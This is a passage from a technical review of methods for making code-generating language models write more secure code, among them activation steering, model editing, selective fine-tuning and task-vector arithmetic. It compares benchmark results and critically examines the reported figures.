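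On the CyberSecEval benchmark with Llama 3.1, THEA improved security by about 15% across 30 types of vulnerability. It reduced buffer overflows (CWE-120) by 43% and SQL injection by 30%, but the use of weak random-number generators (CWE-338) by only 11%. The developers report no loss in the model's performance. Where the repair was weak, they could still use the internal signal to detect the flaw reliably and warn the user. That seems a sensible fallback, because users should know about a flaw even if the method can't fix it.

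### Why a security direction can damage working code

Even with a moderate strength and a gate, a repair direction may change more than security, for example by making programs longer. Yan and Yao add that the attention heads they steer for security are close to components that govern correctness, so steering those heads also affects correctness.

A third reason is that a secure choice has to fit the lines around it, as Lu and colleagues point out about imports and arguments. If steering makes a model write a question mark in the database command but the model does not then pass the email address separately, the program can no longer be injected but also no longer works. Wendlinger and colleagues illustrate the success of SCS-Code with an example that may have this kind of problem. The task is to record a stock purchase in a database. The insecure completion joins three values into the command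 as text. The steered one correctly uses a parameterised query but inserts a fourth value, the word "buy". The command names no columns, so the number of values has to match the table exactly. At most one of the two completions can therefore run, and the prompt does not show which.

A single direction could still improve both security and correctness if it overlapped with the direction for correctness, as Wendlinger and colleagues' security direction does in some code models. They steered six models at a strength of 1 and evaluated them on CodeGuard+. Each arrow points from the untreated model's percentage to the steered model's.

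| Model | Cosine with correctness | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.09 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 75.9 → 78.8 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 73.2 → 76.5 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.44 | 80.3 → 84.4 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.19 | 68.1 → 65.7 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.30 | 73.0 → 72.9 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

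These are joint rates, because the researchers ran the unit tests and two static analysers on the same outputs. A program counted as secure only if both analysers passed it. The joint rate rose in every model, by 4 points on average, although StarCoder2's gain of 0.9 points is within the variation between runs. A separate comparison in the same study lists lower figures for steered Mistral (68.1% and 42.2%), but these are probably a copying error, because they almost exactly match the figures for the untreated CodeLlama.

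Across the five models, the cosines do not predict the change in correctness (rank correlation 0.1). DeepSeek-Coder, with the highest cosine, gained the most in pass@1, but Llama-3.1 gained nearly 3 points with a cosine close to zero, and CodeLlama lost more than 2 points with a cosine of 0.19. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that code models typically lose correctness when they become more secure, while general-purpose models can improve in both, but their results support the claim about code models only for CodeLlama.

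The gains were smaller on CWEval, where the joint rate rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points across the four models tested, from baselines of 14% to 19%. On CodeGuard+, steering had no effect on some vulnerability classes. In the log injection tasks, steered Llama produced a working program in nearly every attempt, but none of the programs were secure. The flagship models also almost always left this flaw in their code.

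### A second direction for correctness

Yan and Yao found that steering the causally ranked heads of Llama-3.1-8B along a single direction towards secure code lowered correctness from 90.2% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting and from 25.5% to 9.8% for code injection. To counter this, their method, DuoSteer, adds a second direction that points from incorrect towards correct code.

To build the correctness direction, the researchers needed pairs of programs that differ in correctness but not in security. The original data had too few such pairs, so they steered the model with the security direction alone, kept the answers that CodeQL rated safe, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones, which gave about 400 pairs per class. Because both programs in each pair are safe, security should largely cancel when the average representation of one group is subtracted from that of the other. GPT-4.1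 again judged correctness, this time with instructions to ignore security problems.

They then repeated the head knockout to find the heads that matter most for correctness. During generation, the output z of each head becomes

z ← z + α_s v_s / σ + α_c v_c / σ

For each head, σ is the list of standard deviations of that head's outputs. The term with the security direction, v_s, applies only at the top security heads, and the term with the correctness direction, v_c, applies only at the top correctness heads. For path traversal, 4 of the 32 heads in one group also belong to the other, and for unsafe deserialisation, 25 of 64 do. Each direction has its own strength, so researchers can steer more strongly toward whichever property needs it.

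The table gives the vulnerability rate followed by the correctness rate, both in percent.

| Class | Questions | Untreated | Security direction only | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 path traversal | 70 | 32.9 / 72.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| CWE-079 cross-site scripting | 51 | 54.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| CWE-094 code injection | 51 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
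| CWE-295 certificate validation | 51 | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| CWE-502 unsafe deserialisation | 51 | 64.7 / 58.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Steering worked best on unsafe deserialisation. CodeQL flagged 33 of the 51 untreated programs and none of the steered ones, while the number of correct programs rose from 30 to 48. Security improved almost as much for cross-site scripting, from 28 flagged programs to 2, but four fewer programs were correct. The study's introduction reports that correctness for cross-site scripting rose to 82.3%, but this is a rise only in comparison with using the security direction alone. Path traversal got worse overall, with two fewer flagged programs but eight fewer correct ones.

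The earlier bounds show that the joint rate rose after steering for three of the classes. For unsafe deserialisation it rose from at most 35.3% to 94.1%, which equals the correctness rate because no programs were flagged after steering. For cross-site scripting it rose from at most 45.1% to at least 78.4%, and for certificate validation from at most 41.2% to at least 53.0%. In the other two classes the possible ranges before and after steering overlap, so the joint rate could have risen or fallen. These results assume that the verdicts of CodeQL and GPT-4.1 are correct.

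The average vulnerability rate over the five classes falls by 26.1 points in these results, although the abstract gives 26.9. The average gain in correctness is 7.5 points in both. Neither average is very informative, because cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation account for almost 90% of the total reduction in vulnerabilities.

For certificate validation, the security direction alone produced the same two rates as the security and correctness directions together. The security direction made 10 more programs correct and one more program vulnerable, so in this class it seems to have encoded something other than security.

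The correctness direction also made code safer in the two best classes, although Yan and Yao did not design it to do so. They attribute this to the cosines between the two directions at the security heads, which are slightly negative for cross-site scripting (−0.12) and close to zero for unsafe deserialisation (−0.04). They take these values to mean that the correctness direction contributes a small component towards security. But a negative cosine means that adding the correctness direction moves a head slightly back towards insecure code. Yu and colleagues suggest, about their own results, that buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable. That may be a better explanation here, though neither study tested it.

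There is good evidence for keeping the directions separate. Yan and Yao also tested a single combined direction, from vulnerable and incorrect programs towards safe and correct ones, with one steering strength. It had a lower product than DuoSteer in every class. For cross-site scripting, the vulnerability rate was 49.0%, compared with 3.9% for DuoSteer. At strengths above 3, the model collapsed in all five classes, producing empty answers, repeated tokens or text that was not code.

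Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strengths for each class on the same questions they used to report the headline figures, which is an important weakness. Their grid had four head counts and five strengths, with a separate strength for each direction, so it allowed at least 100 combinations per class. With only 51 questions, the best combination will look good partly by luck. They therefore repeated the selection on 100 separate pairs per class. The table gives the product of correctness and the non-vulnerable share, in percent.

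| Class | Untreated | Settings chosen on separate pairs | Settings chosen on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| CWE-079 | 40.7 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| CWE-094 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 17.2 |
| CWE-295 | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| CWE-502 | 20.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

DuoSteer still beat the untreated model in four of five classes, though by less than one point for code injection. The two large gains barely shrank, so luck in choosing the settings cannot explain them.

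Unit test results, available for three of the classes, moved in the same direction as GPT-4.1's judgments. The share of programs passing all their tests rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for unsafe deserialisation and from 43.1% to 51.0% for code injection, but fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting. GPT-4.1 had accepted far fewer of the code injection programs as correct, rising from 25.5% to 27.5%, so it was evidently much stricter than the tests in that class, which have only a few fixed cases per task.

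The way the model picks its tokens made more difference. The main results come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Yan and Yao also ran the same settings with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The repair still worked well against cross-site scripting, cutting the vulnerability rate from 66.7% to 7.8% and slightly raising correctness. For unsafe deserialisation, the product reached only 39.6%, compared with 94.1% under greedy decoding. This was still a large improvement on the untreated model's 9.7%, but a developer whose assistant samples its answers would see a much weaker result than under greedy decoding unless someone retuned the strengths under sampling.

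## Changing a small part of the weights instead

Steering repairs a model only while the software running it adds the repair direction at every token. Anyone who runs the same weights with a standard program gets the unrepaired model. Changing the weights avoids this, because the repaired model is an ordinary file of the same size that needs no special software and no extra step during generation. However, the change is always on, so users can't restrict it to risky tokens or turn it down for one project without keeping another copy of the model.

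Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies the activations x. Changing the matrix by ΔW gives

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Ungated steering adds the same vector whatever the model is writing, but the vector added by a weight edit, ΔWx, depends on the layer's input x. A good ΔW could change the layer's output a lot at a database command and very little at an import line. To find such a change, full fine-tuning can adjust all the weights, while model editing adjusts only a small part of them, often one matrix in one layer.

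Researchers developed model editing mainly to correct facts in language models. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) tested it on code generation and summarisation, but not on security. Sun and colleagues published the first systematic study of model editing for secure code in October 2026, covering six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Turning a corrected function into an edit

Sun and colleagues started from 710 functions in Python and C/C++, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. The functions come from the SVEN data and cover the same nine vulnerability classes that Yu and colleagues used. Each pair becomes an edit in three steps:

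1. Compare the two versions and find where the change begins.
2. Keep up to 150 tokens before that point as the prefix, and take the next 50 tokens of the fixed version as the secure suffix.
3. Let the unedited model continue the prefix, and record its answer as the old completion.

For the unsubscribe program, the prefix would end at `WHERE email =`. The secure suffix would start with the question mark and then pass the address separately, and the old completion might be the injectable query. The edit should make the model write the secure suffix after this prefix, and ideally after similar ones. Sun and colleagues kept a pair even if the old completion was already secure, so that every model received the same edits. The 50-token limit is more than enough for a parameterised query, but it cuts off part of any fix that changes several distant lines.

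They then applied three existing editing methods. The simplest is UltraEdit, which Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, designed for making very large numbers of factual corrections. It runs each example through the model once forwards and once backwards. The forward pass supplies h, the activations that enter the chosen matrix at the position of the desired answer. The backward pass supplies a gradient, which indicates how the matrix's output should change to make that answer more likely. After normalising both, UltraEdit turns the gradient into a target change v. It stacks the h vectors of all the edits as the rows of H and the targets as the rows of V, and looks for the ΔW that minimises

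|HΔW − V|² + |ΔW|²

The first term asks each edit to have its intended effect, and the second keeps the change small. The solution takes one calculation:

ΔW = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

With a single edit, the formula reduces to something familiar. Activations x that later reach the matrix produce the extra output

[(x · h) / (1 + |h|²)] × v

Each edit acts as a steering vector v whose strength depends on how much the activation x overlaps with h. If h is (3, 0), an identical x receives 90% of v, while an x of (0, 3) receives nothing. With 710 edits, however, the activations for an unrelated program may overlap a little with many of the stored h vectors and receive a small part of many corrections. This is one way the edits could damage ordinary code.

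DINM, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built to stop models from giving harmful answers, involves a little training. It finds the layer where the activations for safe and unsafe answers differ most, then adjusts one matrix in that layer's MLP for a few steps to reduce

loss = c × (−log P(safe answer)) + KL

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for an unrelated request have moved from their original values, and c sets the balance between the two goals. Sun and colleagues describe DINM differently, as a method that selects neurons by their gradients, and they fixed the layer in advance at the fifth from last, so their results may not represent the original method exactly.

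The third method, DEFER\*, stores the edits in a small added network, called an adapter, and uses a router to choose between the adapter's prediction and the original model's. The original DEFER makes that choice once for a whole sequence. Sun and colleagues changed it to choose at every token, because a security decision can come anywhere in a program. DEFER\* resembles the gated steering described earlier, and it loses the main advantage of an edit because the serving software has to run the adapter and the router.

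### Safer code, but more broken programs

Sun and colleagues measured security on 24 prompts from the nine classes in the editing set, and correctness on HumanEval. The table gives the security ratio, then pass@1, both as percentages averaged over three sampling temperatures.

| Model | Untreated | UltraEdit | DINM | DEFER\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7 / 35.6 | 73.5 / 35.0 | 79.2 / 18.9 | 68.4 / 30.9 |
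| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8 / 25.8 | 68.9 / 25.5 | 74.7 / 9.8 | 63.0 / 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 73.2 / 43.1 | 76.0 / 29.5 | 80.2 / 40.9 | 83.1 / 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.8 / 81.4 | 81.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 72.1 | 81.2 / 70.8 |
| CodeGen-6B | 66.8 / 16.9 | 74.4 / 7.2 | 80.4 / 11.9 | 52.9 / 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 74.1 / 57.0 | 75.4 / 57.4 | 71.4 / 48.6 | 72.5 / 48.1 |

According to the study's abstract, editing improves the security ratio by 15% to 25%, but only 11 of the 54 combinations of method, model and temperature reached 15% or more. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60% to 69% counts as 15%. On average, DINM gained 11.3%, UltraEdit gained 6.5%, and DEFER\* lost about 1%. CoSec, which uses a second, smaller model at every token, gained 1.5%. The gains from UltraEdit and DINM mostly held when prompts were reworded, but they carried over unevenly to vulnerability classes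 outside the editing set.

With so few prompts, even the averages are uncertain. At the lowest temperature, the 95% interval for the untreated Llama-3.1-8B runs from 44.0% to 93.2%. Every method uses the same prompts, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than this interval suggests, but a difference of two or three points means little. CodeQL's results seem reasonably accurate, since Sun and colleagues agreed with 37 of the 40 they checked by hand.

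The loss of correctness varied more than the gain in security. DINM lowered pass@1 in all six models and roughly halved it in Llama-3.1-8B. UltraEdit changed it by less than a point in four models, but lowered it by almost 14 points in DeepSeek-Coder and by more than half in CodeGen. Sun and colleagues rank UltraEdit as the best compromise of the three, using the harmonic mean of the security ratio and pass@1. Those two rates come from different prompts, so their mean doesn't measure how often a model's code is both secure and correct.

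Damage can increase with the number of edits. On Llama-3.2-3B at the lowest temperature, 50 DINM edits raised the security ratio only from 61.3% to 63.1% and lowered pass@1 from 26.7% to 23.1%. All 710 edits raised the security ratio to 70.6% but reduced pass@1 to 12.8%. With UltraEdit, security rose by a similar amount and pass@1 stayed near 27%. Sun and colleagues suggest that DINM's repeated updates interfere with representations that the model uses for all code, whereas UltraEdit's changes are more localised. That explanation fits Llama better than DeepSeek-Coder, where UltraEdit did much more damage than DINM.

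The choice of matrix to edit also matters. An MLP expands the activations with an up-projection matrix and later compresses them with a down-projection matrix. UltraEdit normally edits the up-projection in the second-to-last layer. When Sun and colleagues edited the down-projection instead, Llama's pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 20.5%. They attribute the drop to the down-projection writing directly into the residual stream, which carries the change to every later component.

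Editing at layer 10 with DINM made pass@1 almost collapse in both models tested. For steering, by contrast, the evidence favours the middle layers. One possible reason is that steering a middle layer adds a vector of limited length, while editing a matrix there can change its output by very different amounts for different inputs, and many more layers then build on the result. UltraEdit lowered pass@1 less at layer 10 and reached its best security ratio there in CodeGen, so the best depth depends on the method.

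### Further training to restore correctness

Sun and colleagues' remedy, SafeEdit, starts from a model that UltraEdit has already changed and trains it on general programming exercises. Ordinary training of this kind could overwrite the edit, because both change some of the same weights. SafeEdit therefore adds a penalty:

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …] + μ |θ − θ₀|²

The first part is the usual objective for predicting the next token of a correct solution. The second is a penalty that grows as the weights UltraEdit changed (θ) move away from their values just after the edit (θ₀). All the other weights can change freely. Lowering μ from its default of 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the security ratio by up to 5.3 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and up to 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, so the penalty seems to protect the edit.

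Averaged over eight models, SafeEdit raised pass@1 above UltraEdit's by 11.7, 13.7 and 15.5 points at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The security ratio changed by +7.4, −0.3 and −3.5 points. The pass@1 results at a temperature of 0.1 show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Untreated | UltraEdit | SafeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 27.1 | 29.6 |
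| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 46.7 | 31.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| CodeGen-6B | 18.6 | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59.6 | 60.3 | 71.2 |

Five of the six models scored well above their untreated versions on HumanEval after SafeEdit, so SafeEdit did more than undo the damage from UltraEdit. UltraEdit had not lowered the scores of three of those five. The programming exercises evidently made all five better at HumanEval problems, though any fine-tuning on the same exercises might have done so. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest model, lost almost nine points. It may have had little to learn from the exercises, and the training may have disturbed skills it already had.

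On CodeGuard+, which measures the joint rate, SafeEdit raised secure-pass@1 in all eight models, from 44.3% to 50.3% on average. Sun and colleagues do not report results on this benchmark for UltraEdit alone or for a model trained on the exercises without an edit, so it is unknown how much of the six-point gain came from the edit. Steering achieved something similar with far fewer resources. SafeEdit raised Llama-3.1-8B from 45.9% to 52.9%, and the vector that Wendlinger and colleagues built from 50 pairs also brought that model to 52.9%, though from a higher starting point.

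### Training only selected neurons

Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, looked for the weights that matter to security before training anything. They showed the model pieces of code and prompted it to answer 0 or 1 according to whether the code was secure. From the error L in its answers, they computed a score for each neuron:

score = average over examples of |∂L/∂θ|

Here a neuron is one row of a weight matrix, which produces one number of the layer's output, and θ stands for its weights. A high score means that a small change to the neuron would strongly affect the verdict. In practice, Thang and colleagues used the gradient at the neuron's output, averaged over all tokens. They then trained only the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each matrix, for two passes on secure programs. Both steps drew on a dataset of 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure code.

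The update to a matrix has the form

W′ = W + ΔW, with nonzero rows in ΔW only for the selected neurons

To reduce the number of trained values further, Thang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar gradients into clusters and gave all neurons in a cluster the same row in ΔW. On average, training then adjusts 1.9 million values, compared with 9 billion in full fine-tuning and 6.2 million in LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. GoodVibe still changes many more than 1.9 million weights, because neurons in a cluster share their updates. Without clusters, the selected neurons have about 70 million trainable weights, just under 1% of the model.

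Averaged over six models, the share of programs judged secure rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. Full fine-tuning reached 86.3% in C++ and 83.0% in Java. These are the largest gains of any method discussed so far, but the measurement is weak. The judge was a small language model that Thang and colleagues had trained to recognise vulnerable code. When they used GPT-5.2 as the judge, the gain shrank to 29 points in C++ (46.1% to 75.5%) and 5 points in Java (66.7% to 71.5%).

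Some of the test prompts may also make the untreated models look worse than they are. One published prompt is for a C++ program that copies "a long string that will cause a buffer overflow" into a ten-character array. The untreated model wrote roughly that program, and the repaired one added a length check. If many prompts resemble this one, part of the gain reflects a greater tendency to depart from insecure instructions rather than safer code for ordinary requests. Thang and colleagues did not run functional tests on the programs they judged for security, so the share that were both secure and working is unknown. On four separate benchmarks of general ability, the average loss was about 1%, though the two Qwen models lost more on the coding benchmark.

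The choice of neurons mattered less than the main result suggests, at least for C++. When Thang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons in the same way as a control, the C++ result fell by 24.0% and the Java result by 14.9%. Whether those are percentage points or relative losses, random neurons still produced more than half of the gain in C++, but at most about a third of it in Java.

Selecting the most active neurons instead of those with the largest gradients also did much worse, reaching 50.0% in C++ and 60.8% in Java. This agrees with Yan and Yao's finding that the attention heads with the most readable signal are often not the ones that influence the output. Gradients measure influence, but here it is influence on a verdict rather than on the code the model writes. The small Qwen models that Yu and colleagues tested were close to chance at such verdicts, so it is rather surprising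 that selecting by gradient works this well.

Training each selected neuron separately, without clustering, took more computation but gave higher average security in both languages (90.0% in C++ and 82.6% in Java). These results don't support Thang and colleagues' argument that clustering also prevents overfitting. They cite a drop from 84.0% to 61.3% for Gemma-3-12B in Java without clustering, but their table has these two figures the other way round.

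### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned copies

Building a repair direction means subtracting the activations for insecure code from those for secure code. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, do the same with weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model on secure programs and another on vulnerable ones, using 803 pairs from the SVEN data, and subtract the original weights from each:

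τ(secure) = W(secure) − W(original)

τ(insecure) = W(insecure) − W(original)

Such a difference is a task vector, an idea from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which showed that adding task vectors can give a model new abilities and subtracting them can remove unwanted behaviour. The method, SecVecCoder, combines the two:

W(repaired) = W(original) + τ(secure) − θ τ(insecure)

where θ sets how strongly to push away from the insecure copy.

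The subtraction is useful only if the two copies learned different things. Both see the same tasks in the same format, so both may also learn to write in the style of the training data. Call that shared change a and the security-related change b, so that τ(secure) = a + b and τ(insecure) = a − b. The repaired weights then differ from the original by

(1 − θ)a + (1 + θ)b

With θ = 1.5, the security change b becomes 2.5b, but the shared change a becomes −0.5a, which removes some of any general coding habits that training reinforced. In an invented model with two weights, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.5), the two task vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and the result is (−0.5, 1.25). If b is (0, 2) instead, the cosine is −0.6 and the result is (−0.5, 5), so the unwanted change is smaller relative to the security change.

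Wang and colleagues measured these cosines. After ordinary fine-tuning, they lay between 0.33 and 0.77 in the six models, so the two copies had moved in broadly similar directions. The researchers therefore adopted localized preference optimization, a training method from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), which concentrates on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable programs differ. For a program of n tokens, the score is

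s = (sum of log P over the differing tokens) / n

and the preference for the secure version is Δ = β [s(secure) − s(vulnerable)]. Training the two copies then reduces

loss for the secure copy = log(1 + e^(γ − Δ))

loss for the insecure copy = log(1 + e^(Δ − γ))

so the secure copy learns to prefer the fix and the insecure copy learns the reverse. The constants β and γ control the scale and the target margin, and a small extra term keeps the remaining tokens likely. This lowered the cosines to between −0.73 and 0.03.

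Wang and colleagues tested the method on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks from the nine classes in the training data, with 100 attempts per task. The percentages are joint rates.

| Model | Untreated | Only τ(secure) added | Only τ(insecure) subtracted | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
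| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |

The gains range from 2.1 to 36.0 points. Adding only the secure task vector gives the secure copy, which is what ordinary preference training produces. Also subtracting the insecure vector improved on that copy by 11 points on average, which is good evidence that the vulnerable programs contributed something that training on the secure side alone did not. Correctness mostly held up. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, pass@1 rose from 81.2% to 97.2%, and the largest loss in any model was 3.6 points.

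The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose their settings on the same 17 tasks that they used for the final results. They compared three kinds of training, three ways of combining the vectors and seven strengths, and chose the combination with the best average. They had set aside six other tasks for validation but do not seem to have used them for this choice. One task is worth about six points, so the gain in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B amounts to about six additional tasks. The selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large, but it could easily explain the two-point gain in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

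### How much retraining is left

Only UltraEdit repairs the weights without a training loop. It took about 95 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, and its average gain in security was modest. DINM trains briefly on each example, and DEFER\* trains its adapter. SafeEdit departs furthest from the original idea. After the edit, it updates all the model's weights in two full passes over the programming exercises, which took more than seven hours on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B. It is better described as fine-tuning that protects an earlier edit.

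GoodVibe also fine-tunes the model, but only a small share of its weights, and *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) classifies it as fine-tuning. The same study criticises such methods for requiring a new training run for each model family. The extra training is a fair objection, but steering has a similar limitation, since researchers have to compute a new repair direction for each model.

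SecVecCoder first has to train both copies, which takes 0.7 to 1.8 GPU-hours per model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls task-vector arithmetic "training-free", but that is true only of the arithmetic. Once the copies exist, changing θ requires only addition and subtraction, so a developer can adjust the strength of the repair without more training, much as with steering.

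Steering with a vector from a model's own activations can only strengthen or weaken something the model already computes, but training on hundreds or thousands of secure programs can teach it a fix it did not know. The success of GoodVibe and SecVecCoder is therefore not evidence that the original models already knew the fixes. UltraEdit is an intermediate case, because its changes are small but each one comes from a secure suffix that the researchers supplied.

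## Whether repairs hold on new prompts, languages and models

Researchers build a repair from a limited set of examples, but developers will use it on tasks outside that set. Even for a familiar kind of flaw, the prompt may be worded differently, the code may be in another programming language, or the model may be different. Success with one of these changes is weak evidence of success with the others. For example, a direction that still works on a reworded Python task might do nothing for C.

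The main studies held out quite different things:

| Method | New tasks | New languages | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-Code | CodeGuard+ and CWEval | C, C++, Go and JavaScript, with a direction from Python | Rebuilt for each of six models |
| DuoSteer | SeCodePLT questions | None, Python only | Rebuilt for a second model |
| Mixture of Corrections | Separate prompts from the SVEN test set | None | Rebuilt for three model sizes, and vectors moved to three sibling models |
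| UltraEdit, DINM, DEFER\* | 24 prompts, plus variants of one SQL injection task | None for security | Edited separately in six models |

### New tasks and reworded prompts

The steering studies used separate data to build and test their repairs. Wendlinger and colleagues took their 50 pairs from a synthetic dataset and made sure that none overlapped with the benchmarks. Yan and Yao drew the tasks for their pairs from four collections and tested on a fifth. Their gains therefore cannot come from using the test programs to build the repairs.

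DuoSteer has a separate direction, set of heads and strength for each vulnerability class, so steering requires knowing a prompt's class, which real prompts don't specify. Applying all the directions at once would avoid this, but Sandoval, whose method also uses one vector per vulnerability type, lists as an open question whether such vectors can be combined without interfering. SCS-Code uses one vector for all classes, and the Mixture of Corrections uses its probes to choose which correction to apply.

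Sun and colleagues tested whether model editing still works when the prompt changes. They took one Python task prone to SQL injection and wrote variants with the same intended behaviour. Some variants rewrite or remove the comments, and others change the metadata, move fixed parameters into environment variables or switch to another database interface. They used CodeQL to check whether the completions were secure. The table gives the security ratio on these variants, averaged over the six models, at three sampling temperatures.

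| Method | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 95 | 91 | 80 |
| UltraEdit | 97 | 94 | 88 |
| DINM | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| DEFER\* | 84 | 88 | 84 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the gains from most editing methods remain stable under these changes. At low temperature, though, the untreated models were already secure on nearly every variant, so a repair with no effect would have looked just as stable. The results at temperature 0.8 are more informative because the untreated models had room to improve. DINM raised the security ratio in all six models, by 15 points on average. UltraEdit gained 8 points, but most of that came from CodeGen-6B, which went from 63.2% to 99.1%. At the same temperature, UltraEdit cut CodeGen's pass@1 on HumanEval from 14.0% to 2.5%. The researchers did not run functional tests on the variants, so some of the programs counted as secure may not work.

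The test is also very small. It probably used 17 variants, because many of the scores at the lowest temperature are 94.1%, 88.2% or 76.5%, which match 16, 15 and 13 out of 17. Every variant involves the same choice between a placeholder and joined text. The 710 edits covered this vulnerability class, and models handle it comparatively well even without a repair. The result cannot show whether an edit would still work if the prompt were reworded in a path traversal task, where the fix is less uniform, or in any C program.

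A harder test would use the tiny random changes that Sternfeld and colleagues used to make untreated models drop security checks. Prompts designed to evade the repair would be an even harder test, and whether repairs withstand them is another of Sandoval's open questions.

### Steering can push single prompts the wrong way

A direction that helps on average may still make some outputs worse. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how often this happens, though not for code. The researchers steered the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set they built a direction from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. They compared the scores that the model assigns to the two possible answers just before it chooses:

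m = score(wanted answer) − score(other answer)

Δm = m with steering − m without steering

The average Δm was positive, but Δm was negative for about a third of the questions, meaning that steering made the wanted answer less likely. The share of questions with a negative Δm ranged from 3% in the most responsive set to 50% in the least responsive.

A negative Δm changes the model's answer only when m was close to zero before steering. If m is +0.3 for a prompt and steering changes it by −0.5, the model switches from the wanted answer to the other one, but if m is +4, the same change leaves the answer as it was. The share of answers that steering switches from wanted to unwanted should therefore be smaller than a third.

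Two measurements predicted which sets would respond well. One was how closely the differences within the training pairs agreed in direction. The other was how well the two groups of activations separated along the line between their averages:

d′ = distance between the two averages / standard deviation along the line

Steering might be less dependable for C code than Melo and colleagues' ranking results suggest. Their directions ranked most pairs of flawed and fixed C programs correctly, which suggests fairly consistent differences, but their probes separated single programs poorly, with a best AUC of 0.648. If the scores of flawed and fixed programs follow normal distributions of equal width, that AUC puts the two averages only about half a standard deviation apart (a d′ of about 0.5), so the groups overlap heavily.

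The one-third figure comes from one older model answering questions about personality, so it is not an estimate for code. However, the method is similar to SCS-Code's. Both record activations at the letter of the chosen answer and add the difference between the averages in the middle layers.

The code studies report totals, which hide this kind of variation. DuoSteer reduced the flagged answers to path traversal questions from 23 to 21 out of 70. Steering could have repaired two programs and left the rest alone, or repaired twelve and made ten others vulnerable. Yan and Yao did test the difference between steered and unsteered results question by question. The gain in their combined score was significant in three of five classes, borderline for code injection, and within the noise for path traversal. A count of the programs that steering made insecure would be more useful to a developer,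 who receives a single program.

### From Python to other languages

Wendlinger and colleagues steered the model in every language with a direction built from pairs of Python programs. In principle this should work, because both programs in a pair are in the same language, and subtracting one from the other should remove whatever is particular to that language. To check, they also built directions from C++ and Java pairs and compared the three at layer 15. The table gives the cosine similarities.

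| Model | Python and C++ | Python and Java | C++ and Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Llama's Python and Java directions have a cosine of 0.58, so a step along the Python direction moves 58% of its length along the Java direction. The part perpendicular to the Java direction is larger, at 81% of the step's length, and may do nothing for Java or may disturb something else. The two directions are much closer together in the three code models.

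The question format alone cannot explain the high cosines between the three directions in Llama-3.1. All three come from the same question, which asks the model to choose between (A) and (B), so their similarity might come from the format and have little to do with security. But the researchers built a direction for functional correctness in the same way, and its cosine with the Python security direction was only 0.02.

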